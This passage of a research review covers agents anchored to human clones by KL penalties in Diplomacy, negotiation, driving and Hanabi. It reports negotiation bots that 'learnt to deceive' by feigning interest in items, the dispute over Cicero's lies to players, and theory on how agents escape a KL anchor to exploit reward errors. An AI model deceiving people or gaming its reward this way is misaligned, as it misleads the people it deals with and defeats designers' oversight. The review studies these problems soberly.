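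Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its accuracy stayed high. DNVI and DORA did far worse on both measures, and their play diverged from human play as training progressed. DNVI and Diplodocus both began as imitations of human players, but only Diplodocus stayed close to human play, which is the most direct evidence in these experiments that human initialisation alone does not prevent drift.

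However, the accuracy figures measure the proposal network, not the moves that Diplodocus plays. Half of that network's training targets came from the higher λ of 0.1, which is meant to keep play close to the clone. Diplodocus chooses its own moves at λ = 0.0001, so they could match human choices less often. The test positions also came only from human games, as in the earlier experiments.

The researchers also tested each agent in a mixed population. They added it to a pool of eight baseline agents, drew the seven players for each game at random from the pool, and ran 1,000 games.

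| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| BRBot (best response to the clone) | 18% |
| DNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |

Each figure has a standard error of about one point. The first seven agents share a network architecture, while FPPI-2 and SearchBot used their published networks, so those two agents' low scores may partly reflect older designs. The pool probably favoured Diplodocus somewhat, because five of the eight baselines also used DiL-piKL and nearly all relied on human-trained networks. The test therefore measures success among human-like programs, and these programs may differ from human players in the same ways that clones do.

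### The tournament with people

The researchers ran 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid participants by the hour instead of by results. The agents Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each.

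The ratings below cover the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-rated human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are large. The results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, and do not by themselves clearly separate it from BRBot, but they do indicate at least expert-level play in this group. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

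The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is more secure, at 14 percentage points, nearly three times its standard error. A version of DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, yet the seven-player agent ranked in the bottom third of a mixed field. Its style of play, unlike that of humans, was a handicap in Diplomacy without messages, but its 13% share was still only slightly below an average player's.

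Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each saw seven games by each of the four agents. All three chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless" and preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner. Another found Diplodocus-Low very weak.

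The experts' criticism of DORA partly fits the idea of foreign conventions. One expert thought it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would probably do. The experts also saw plainly bad play, such as needless fights with several neighbours at once and easily avoidable blunders. Some of the fights might have made sense among copies of DORA, but the blunders suggest that it was also a less skilled player.

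The reviews also contain signs of useful drift. One expert wrote that Diplodocus-Low made some moves that one would not expect from a person but that were stronger than a person's. Its low λ should allow such moves, although one expert's impression of seven games is weak evidence.

### BRBot: the best response to a clone

BRBot uses a human clone only to model the other players, much as Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agent did. It was trained like Diplodocus, except that one player in each game had λ = 0 and maximised only its score, while the other six had a practically infinite λ and played like the clone. BRBot therefore learned an approximate best response to imitated human play.

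If the clone were a perfect model of people, no agent could do better against people on average than an exact best response to the clone. BRBot came sixth in the tournament, so the clone was a useful model. In the population test, though, BRBot scored 18%, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the difference to the clone's mistakes. People are less likely than the clone to play very bad moves, so a strategy that waits for such moves does worse against people. BRBot can also overfit to the clone's habits. Its value network has a related problem, because it learns what positions are worth when the other players continue like the clone. Some defensive positions, known as stalemate lines, are safe only if the defender plays accurately. A clone often fails to hold them, so BRBot may rate an attack as likely to succeed where a human would stop it. In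 DiL-piKL, most bad moves become less likely the more they would hurt the player, which should give a better estimate of what positions are worth.

The expert reviews give some support to this account. One reviewer thought BRBot did best when its neighbours made severe mistakes. Another said it sometimes gave absurd support orders and signalled eagerly to every country at once, which made its signals worthless. Perhaps the clone did not penalise such signals, which would have given BRBot little reason to learn restraint, but nobody tested how the clone responded to them.

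### What each use of human data contributed

Diplodocus used human data to initialise its networks and to anchor both its training and its search during play. The experiments separate the effects of these three uses reasonably well.

Starting training from the human clone gave the smallest and least durable gain. DNVI scored two points more than DORA in the population test. The gain was 7 to 10 points in the 2021 matches against SearchBot, but scores against human-like opponents tended to fall as training continued. Keeping the clone's proposals fixed during training preserved more of the benefit and raised the population score to 20%.

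Anchoring the search also did little by itself to raise scores. With networks trained only by imitation, Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL scored about the same as ordinary Hedge in the population test. This agrees with the piKL experiments in Diplomacy, where a small λ improved scores only slightly over search without an anchor.

Anchored training made a large difference. DNVI remained far behind Diplodocus when both used the same search settings, even though both had started from human clones. Anchored training also made DiL-piKL much better than Hedge as the search used during play, probably because DiL-piKL examines positions that human-like players would reach, and anchored training teaches the value network to judge those positions. Anchoring both training and search therefore worked much better than anchoring search alone, and the 13- or 14-point gap between DNVI and Diplodocus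 can't simply be divided into a share for each.

Two comparisons are missing. Nobody trained an anchored agent from randomly initialized networks, which would show whether the human starting point still matters once the anchor is in place. DNVI also did not play in the human tournament, so the evidence that self-play drifts from a human start, and that this drift lowers scores, comes from held-out human moves and games against programs. The only unanchored self-play agent that people played against was DORA, which was trained without human games.

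## Negotiation in English: early bots and Cicero

The Diplomacy agents in the previous section could not talk. Language leaves much more room for convention drift, because almost any word could have meant something else. Two copies of an agent can settle on a private code that earns them as many points as English would. Researchers at Facebook met this problem in 2017 in a small bargaining game. The company, by then called Meta, later built an agent that negotiates in English while playing Diplomacy. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to the moves but not to the network that writes the messages.

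### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 written negotiations between people. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. They chat freely, then each enters the deal they think they made. If the entries conflict, or the players give up after ten turns, both score 0.

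The researchers first trained a network to imitate the human messages. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it negotiate with a second network and used reinforcement learning to train it on the points it won. The actions in this training were words, so it made the words in successful dialogues more probable.

When training updated both networks, their messages diverged from human language. This could happen because points depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded the networks for using English. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the partner, a network trained only to imitate human dialogue, so that the learner had to stay intelligible to it. They also made one imitation update on the human data after every four reinforcement learning updates.

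With both remedies in place, the language changed little. Perplexity on human messages (e raised to the average cross-entropy per word, where lower means better prediction) rose from 5.47 for the clone to 5.86 after reinforcement learning, or about 0.07 nats per word. When the networks ranked each real human message among 2,083 candidates, its average rank barely changed, from 522 to 518. Lewis and colleagues point out that higher perplexity need not mean worse English, since a tougher negotiator has different things to say.

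They also tried planning with rollouts. Before each message, the agent sampled ten candidates, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The scores below count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Score against the clone | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
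| Clone with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.7 points against the clone but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The clone often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent trained as a best response to a clone, had a similar weakness. According to the paper's introduction, the agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the imitation agents in negotiations with people. That is true of the negotiations that ended in a deal (6.4 points against 6.2), but not of the average over all negotiations.

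The agent with rollouts also used some ordinary phrases in new ways. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human data these phrases usually come at the end of a negotiation, so the model may have learned that people rarely argue after them. In another dialogue, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for the books as well, then gave them up as a concession and scored all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They found numerous cases, but give no count and no comparison with the clone, which might also ask for worthless items by accident.

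### The story of the shutdown

In late July 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its chatbots in alarm because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including an Australian channel's reference to an "artificial intelligence emergency". It also printed part of the bots' exchange, in which one repeatedly wrote that balls "have zero to me to me to me".

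The researchers had changed the training and carried on. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces how some reports turned reprogramming into a shutdown. Gizmodo adds that Facebook did end the bots' conversation, but not out of panic. The Register's correction wrongly attributed the garbled messages to a software bug, whereas the paper describes them as a result of training both networks to score points.

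Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told reporters that agents can invent codewords, for example by repeating a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. That would be a very pure case of convention drift. But the paper describes the drifted pair in one sentence and reports no scores for it. The printed exchange does not show that the repetitions had a stable meaning, and some of it may have been a breakdown.

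### Keeping the words and losing the meaning

A penalty for unlikely English would have stopped the "to me to me" messages, but it wouldn't prevent subtler drift. If two bargaining agents swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball", their sentences would still be fluent, and a language model given only the text would have no basis for penalizing them. An anchor that is also given the speaker's item values could detect the swap, because people who value hats don't usually ask for balls.

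Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied this problem in 2019 with two agents that translated French into German by way of English. When the agents were rewarded only for the quality of the German, the English drifted. Rewarding fluent English helped with the syntax, and results were best when the English also had to match a picture of what the sentence described. In 2021 Athul Paul Jacob, Mike Lewis and Jacob Andreas tried a different remedy in a strategy game where one network writes instructions and another carries them out. Training on many tasks at once reduced drift in what the instructions meant, probably because a private code that suits one task is often useless in the next.

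Designers can also remove free text from negotiation. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that began by imitating human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. They negotiate through a fixed protocol of binding contracts. The meaning of a proposal cannot drift because the protocol fixes it, but the agents cannot chat with a human ally.

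### How Cicero writes a message

Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players hold private conversations before submitting their orders. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built it from a text generator and a separate planner. The connection between them is an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. During a turn, Cicero works as follows:

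1. A clone of human play reads the board and the conversation and estimates each player's likely orders.
2. piKL search adjusts these estimates, using the clone as its anchor and a value network to judge the results.
3. Cicero picks its own move, and a move that it would like the recipient to make.
4. The text generator writes candidate messages that fit these two moves.
5. Filters discard nonsense, contradictions and messages that would harm Cicero's position.
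6. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn plays its latest plan.

Cicero's text generator is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. After training on internet text, it learned to predict the next message in 40,408 human Diplomacy games, which contained almost 13 million messages. The training input included the board, the conversation, the writer's skill rating and an intent. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to the top level.

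Human messages don't come with intents attached, so the researchers had to infer them. The moves that players went on to make were unreliable labels, because a player may lie or change plans. The researchers instead trained another model to predict moves from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. To label a message, they cut the conversation off there, added an artificial agreement from both sides, and used this model to predict both players' moves. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the predicted moves contained the ones the message described 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. A human lie is therefore usually labelled with the moves it promised, so the generator learns to write messages that match their intents.

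Two expert players on the research team judged messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the generator had written each one. When the generator was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages fitted the agent's plan. This rose to 83% with the board added and 93% with the intent as well. The players rated 37% of the full version's messages as high quality by human standards, compared with 21% for the conversation-only version.

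### Planning around what people say

False messages can easily mislead the human clone. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the clone, playing England, was 94% likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the clone's probability of moving to Belgium rose to 85%. Human players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the clone treats the thanks as evidence of one. piKL corrects this because it also accounts for each move's value to England.

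For each other player, Cicero runs a separate two-player search, so that a private conversation with Austria does not affect what it expects from France. As in Diplodocus, these searches use a range of λ values, here mostly between 0.001 and 0.3. Cicero then chooses the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a),

where u is the expected score, τ is the human clone and λ is 0.003. An action that the clone considers ten times less likely than another needs an advantage of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7% of the total score. Cicero therefore follows human habits closely when predicting other players, and fairly loosely when choosing its own move.

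### Which parts received reinforcement learning

Cicero's text generator was not trained with reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues state that they did not attempt reinforcement learning with conversations in the loop, and their list of Cicero's models confirms this.

| Part of Cicero | What it learned from | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Text generator | Internet text, then human Diplomacy messages | No |
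| Models that label or propose intents | Human games and conversations | No |
| Clone used as the anchor during play | Human moves and conversations | No |
| Nonsense filters | Human messages and faulty versions of them | No |
| Model that decides whom to message | The timing of human messages | No |
| Policy and value networks, which do not read messages | Human games, then self-play | Yes |

Cicero's self-play, like Diplodocus's, is anchored to a human clone, with λ fixed at 0.03. Simulating conversations would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used a clone that predicts all seven players' orders together. Allies who have talked tend to make matching moves, and the clone reproduces this pattern without seeing the conversations. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with the value network from self-play and 25.8% with one trained only on human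 games.

Reward still affects what Cicero writes. The generator defines a probability P(y | x, z) for each message y, given the situation x and the intent z. A pure imitator would combine this with the human distribution of intents:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x).

Cicero keeps the first factor, which comes from human text, and replaces the second with the planner's choice. Its messages therefore express plans chosen for reward, in wording that imitates how people express such plans. The separation is imperfect because people rarely announce a hostile plan honestly, so a message based on a hostile intent would have to be unlike the generator's training data. To reduce this problem, the planner normally considers only those moves for the recipient that the imitation model rates at least a tenth as likely as its top choice.

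One filter also selects messages by their estimated value. It compares eight candidates, and if their effects on Cicero's expected score differ enough, it discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. This makes a message at most 1.6 times (8/5) as likely as it was among the candidates, and the researchers set the filter to act only about 15% of the time. The selection pressure is mild and does not change the generator's weights.

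Imitation alone produced many faulty messages, so Cicero used other filters as well. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, together rejected 53% of the generator's messages in live games. A separate check removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely.

### The human league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked tenth of all 83 participants, and several of those above it had played only once. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it ranked second. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it placed in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

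The other players did not know that an AI was in their games, although the website carried a general notice about AI research. Only one player voiced a suspicion, after play had ended.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate, though less than it helps people. Brown and colleagues counted moves that one country supported and another made. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these per game. The orders it had planned before any conversation would have produced 2.1, and the human players averaged 3.5.

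It is less clear how much Cicero's messages helped it win. Against six imitation agents, it scored 13.7% when silent, 32.0% normally, and 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages as usual. But imitation agents respond to the sheer number of friendly messages, much as the clone was misled by Russia's thanks. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made almost no difference. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero with different levels of communication. The best level gained about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference that could be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

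### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based this claim on the fact that each message starts from the move Cicero intends to make at that moment. The planner doesn't choose a false move to announce.

In *AI deception*, a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues dispute the claim. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't merely have changed its mind, because the agreement with Germany came first. They also cite a game in which Cicero dropped out for ten minutes and said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta replied to press questions that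 Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in products, but it did not address the examples.

A broken promise can have several causes, and it is impossible to tell which from the final orders alone. A message is a lie in the usual sense if it contradicts what the sender plans at the time. If the message matched Cicero's plan and the plan changed later, the message was true when Cicero sent it, though the other player may still suffer for having believed it. Cicero replans after every message and has no step for warning people who relied on an earlier plan. The generator can also contradict its intent by mistake.

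Cicero's planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and an imitation model fills in the rest of the intent. A promise to help next year therefore reflects what a person might plan in that position, not a move Cicero has planned. This could explain some apparent betrayals without any plan to deceive, but it does not excuse a false promise about the current turn. The filter that discards harmful messages also makes Cicero less open, because it removes messages that would reveal an attack to its target. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably came from the human training data. Brown and colleagues report that the generator tended to invent details of a personal life, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

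Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero in 24 games, each with two to four people who knew they were facing AI players. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers used a language parser to extract promised moves from messages and compared these with the final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 1.5% |

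By this count, Cicero kept its word more often than people did. But only about half of the messages that the detector flagged in a validation sample were real broken commitments. The detector also misses vague promises, such as an offer of alliance, and counts unannounced changes of plan as broken commitments. The researchers used logs of Cicero's intents to study persuasion, but not to separate lies from changed plans. The figures are therefore evidence that Cicero rarely broke specific promises, but they do not show how often it lied.

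The human players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. They were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies from other people. They also lied more to Cicero than to one another, labelling about 5% of their own messages to it as lies and about 2% of their messages to other people.

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a person had not been planning, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Players also became good at recognising it, and by the end of a game their guesses reached an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 means finding every AI player with no false accusations. The 2022 players, by contrast, had no reason to look for an AI. These differences are not evidence that reinforcement learning had changed Cicero's English,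 because its text generator learned only by imitation. Imperfect imitation and the planner's choice of topics are enough to make an agent sound odd.

### Later language-model agents

*DipLLM* (2025) uses a large language model to choose moves. A full set of orders has too many possible combinations for the model to handle well in one step, so *DipLLM* splits the choice into a sequence of smaller decisions. It then fine-tunes the model on these decisions, with an equilibrium policy as the target. In games against six copies of DipNet, the early imitation agent, fine-tuning improved results only a little without the smaller decisions, but a lot with them.

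Training a model toward an equilibrium differs from rewarding it directly for winning, although the equilibrium depends on the players' rewards. Before fine-tuning, the model gave little probability to some important opening moves when playing England, and afterwards its choices were closer to the equilibrium policy. We can't tell from this shift whether its play became more or less human. An equilibrium can include a penalty for leaving human play, as in piKL, and how far the target is from human play depends on whether it does. The good results against DipNet suggest that the new moves at least work against human-like opponents.

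*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by Alexander Duffy and colleagues, presents software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including messages, without any Diplomacy training. These agents receive no reward from Diplomacy, and they aren't kept close to a model trained to imitate human Diplomacy players. The way they negotiate comes from their general training, which, unlike Cicero's, often applies reinforcement learning to the text itself.

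## How well a KL penalty keeps behaviour human

In Diplomacy, a KL penalty toward a clone of human play kept Diplodocus's play close to that of people throughout self-play. Researchers have also tried such penalties in simulated driving and in the card game Hanabi, where an agent must also fit in with human habits. The penalty helped in most of these tests, though the amount of human data it needed varied widely. In theory, a policy can have a small KL divergence from a clone of human play and still do things that no person would do.

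### Driving with a human anchor

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers on nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no terms for keeping to a lane, driving at a normal speed or giving way.

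The researchers cloned human driving from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of recordings and used each clone as a fixed anchor. They then trained new policies by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The penalty was forward KL, KL(anchor‖policy), with λ = 0.075, computed in the situations the policy itself reached.

The policies started from random networks, so human driving affected them only through the penalty. The Diplomacy experiments had left open whether an agent trained with such a penalty also needs to start from a human clone. In this driving task, the penalty worked without starting from a clone.

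Policies trained with and without the penalty became about equally good at reaching their destinations safely when driving among copies of themselves. But the policy trained with the penalty stayed close to the anchor, while the other policy's KL divergence from it kept rising throughout training. To test whether this difference mattered, each policy controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes, where the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

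| Human driving in the anchor | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

An anchor based on 30 minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. However, the car left the road more than twice as often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The 10-minute anchor also reduced at-fault collisions, but total collisions rose and the success rate fell. (The collision rates have margins of error of about half a percentage point.)

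The remaining collisions were also milder. With the penalty, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that level.

Much of the difference between the policies was in their speed. The unpenalised policy took 38 steps on average to arrive, and the penalised one took 64. Training discounted the reward by 1% for each step of a tenth of a second, so arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 was worth 0.53. Compared with the human driver's position at the same moment, the unpenalised car was off by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres sideways. The penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. This looks mostly like reward-driven drift, in which the policy rushed because arriving sooner gave a higher reward. A simple penalty for speeding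 might have prevented some of the same collisions, but this was not tested.

### What replayed traffic leaves out

Replayed vehicles do not react to the policy. If the policy stops where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind may drive into it, though a real driver would often brake. The researchers therefore counted at-fault collisions separately.

Cornelisse and colleagues also ran tests in which the other vehicles followed a simple formula for keeping a safe distance. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in traffic that reacted. The success rate rose from 90.8% to 93.1% in replay and stayed at about 89% in reactive traffic. The formula isn't a good model of human driving either, so neither test shows how people would respond to these cars.

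The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. Training used the road maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, although the penalised policies were not trained on how most of those journeys went. With the same 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions in the 200 difficult scenes fell from 34.6% with 10 training scenes to 5.9% with 1,000 and 2.6% with 50,000.

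A large imitation model can also work as the anchor. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used one to train a small driving policy, with the penalty in the reverse direction, KL(policy‖anchor). On a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated driving with recordings, their policy scored 0.741, against 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the anchor. On the same type of benchmark, the 30-minute anchor raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. Both directions of KL can make driving more human-like, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show which is better.

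Chang and colleagues also added a reward of ln τ(a), the logarithm of the anchor's probability for the chosen action. This reward favours the most common human action over the full human mixture. If human drivers go right 90% of the time, a policy that always goes right earns an average of −0.11, while one that copies the human proportions earns −0.33. If a designer gave this reward and the KL penalty equal weight, with no other reward, the best policy would go right about 98.8% of the time.

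### How strong the penalty has to be in Hanabi

Hanabi tests conventions more directly than driving does, because players depend on their partners' hints. The team scores 0 after three mistakes and 25 for a perfect game.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained two-player agents that started from the same human clone and differed only in the strength of the penalty. They gave KL(anchor‖policy) a weight of λ and the usual reinforcement learning objective a weight of 1 − λ, so their λ values are not comparable with piKL's. The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves in held-out games and averaged 19.5 points playing with itself.

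| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without a penalty, self-play halved the accuracy of a policy that started as a clone of human play. A penalty weight of λ = 0.01 was too small to prevent this. Agents trained with λ = 0 and 0.01 did much better than the clone in self-play, but their scores dropped sharply when they partnered with the clone.

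The penalty also made the agents stronger, up to a point. The best average score was 23.4, at λ = 0.13. As in StarCraft, staying near human play seems to have helped the agents find good strategies. At λ = 0.70, the agent kept more of the clone's weaknesses, such as ending games by making three mistakes.

The right strength may also depend on how long training lasts. KL divergence kept increasing during training with the smaller weights, but fell after an initial rise with the larger ones. An agent whose play looks close enough to human play after 20 billion steps could therefore move further away if training continued.

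### How much human data is enough

Dizdarević and colleagues also released 1,858 two-player games and invited researchers to build agents that play well with human-like partners. The team made these partners by training AI agents to imitate the play in 101,096 games, then improving them through self-play with a KL penalty.

An agent trained from the small dataset with the same method scored 12.76 with these partners, which themselves averaged 22.76. An agent trained as a best response to a small-data clone scored 19.41. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored highest at 21.04. It first trains an agent to take hints literally, then builds more elaborate interpretations from there.

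The anchored agent still predicted human moves better than either of these stronger agents. Its cross-entropy on human games was 0.96, compared with 1.33 for off-belief learning and 10.82 for the best response (lower is better). Imitating most human moves well was not enough to match the stronger agents' scores, because a few misunderstood hints can wipe out the whole score in this game.

Thirty minutes of human data (about 18,000 decisions) helped in driving, while more than 1,800 games (about 120,000 moves) were too few in Hanabi. This is probably because driving recordings show ordinary habits, such as keeping a normal speed, almost continuously, and self-play can teach the rest. Many Hanabi conventions, however, apply only to particular combinations of hints and cards.

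The clone that Fukushima and Puphal tested, which learned from 1,700 of the same games, fits this explanation. Whether it kept a convention depended on how often the convention appeared in the data, not on how much it helped players. For example, people occasionally play a newly drawn card that no hint has touched, and these plays succeed far more often than the literal information would predict. The clone had learned to make such plays but not when to make them. It made only a few, and 95.5% of them failed. A KL penalty that keeps an agent close to this clone would encourage the same mistakes.

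### Anchored Hanabi agents with human partners

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the tests with the most human participants, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They started with about 240,000 online games and used the anchor in three stages.

1. They trained a human clone, then used piKL search to generate games at several strengths of penalty, always with the original clone as the anchor. A new network learned to imitate these games. This gave them a model of human players of different skill levels, including stronger ones than the first clone.
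2. They trained an agent to play well with that model. In each position, the agent chose the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a), the same rule that Cicero used for its own moves. With λ = 0.1, an action that people take ten times less often had to be worth 0.23 points more.
3. During games, the agent ran another piKL search to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Its anchor in this stage was the trained agent.

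In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with the anchored agent, one with an ordinary best response to the human clone, and one with a human expert they did not know. The anchored agent averaged 17.18 points, the best response 16.73 and the human experts 14.54. The difference between the two agents is much smaller than the standard errors of about 1.3 points. Experts share conventions that beginners don't know, and among the 14 testers who were experts themselves, human expert partners did best, with 23.14 points against 19.29 for the anchored agent.

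In the second experiment, expert players alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with the anchored agent and 32% of those games were perfect, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the best response. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games), and the players knew which agent they were playing with.

Hu and colleagues did not have enough human games to test the three stages separately, so the improvement, if real, could come from the better model of human players, the penalty in training, or search during play. The human evidence is therefore encouraging but weaker than the evidence from simulated partners.

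### An imitator that does not know what people would do

All of these methods rely on the anchor to estimate what a person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that these estimates become unreliable in new situations, even if the anchor makes perfect inferences from its data.

Suppose an imitator learns from recorded drivers who never came to a flooded road. It considers two explanations of the data, one in which the drivers would turn back at a flood and one in which they would drive through. Both predict the recordings equally well, so no amount of ordinary driving data can rule out the second. The imitator gives the second explanation a weight of 1 in 1,000 because it seems less plausible.

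Now suppose that driving through earns more reward. An agent that always drives through adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of KL divergence at the edge of the water and almost none after that. Once the car is in the water, an imitator that takes past actions into account treats the driver as one who goes through floods, so it predicts that the car will keep going.

The general argument is short. Let the imitator ξ be a weighted average of possible human policies, and let w be the weight of one policy π. For any sequence of actions h, ξ(h) is at least w · π(h), because the average includes that term and the others can't be negative. Therefore

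KL(π‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w),

however long the sequence is. An agent can follow π forever for one fixed cost.

Cohen and colleagues apply this to an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. "Act like the demonstrators until something new happens, then maximise reward" is a fairly simple explanation if the reward is simple to describe. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, following an explanation 100 bits longer adds about 69 nats of KL divergence in total. That is 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions, and the average keeps falling as the sequence gets longer.

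The argument has practical limits. A penalty strong enough for 69 nats to outweigh the reward gained would still prevent the behaviour, though it might also prevent useful learning. The agent also has to discover the strategy, and a neural network trained on human data is not an ideal reasoner. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and saw the results as evidence that the problem could plausibly occur in practice, but they say that systems at the time were too weak to show the exact failure their theorems describe.

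The driving and Hanabi clones had a different problem in unfamiliar situations. The 10-minute driving clone was often confidently wrong about what humans would do in new scenes, when it should have been uncertain. A KL penalty then pulls the agent toward the clone's mistakes, rather than giving it too much freedom as an uncertain clone would. More human data reduces both problems in situations the data cover, but does little for situations nobody recorded.

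### Rewards with rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied whether the penalty prevents an agent from exploiting a reward that sometimes greatly overestimates how good an outcome is.

How well a KL penalty keeps behaviour human depends on how quickly large errors become rare. For example, a reward might exceed a value t with probability 1/t² under the anchor. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly so. A reward above 1,000,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻¹².

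Suppose a policy picks one of these outcomes 0.1% of the time and otherwise copies the anchor. Its KL divergence from the anchor is at most

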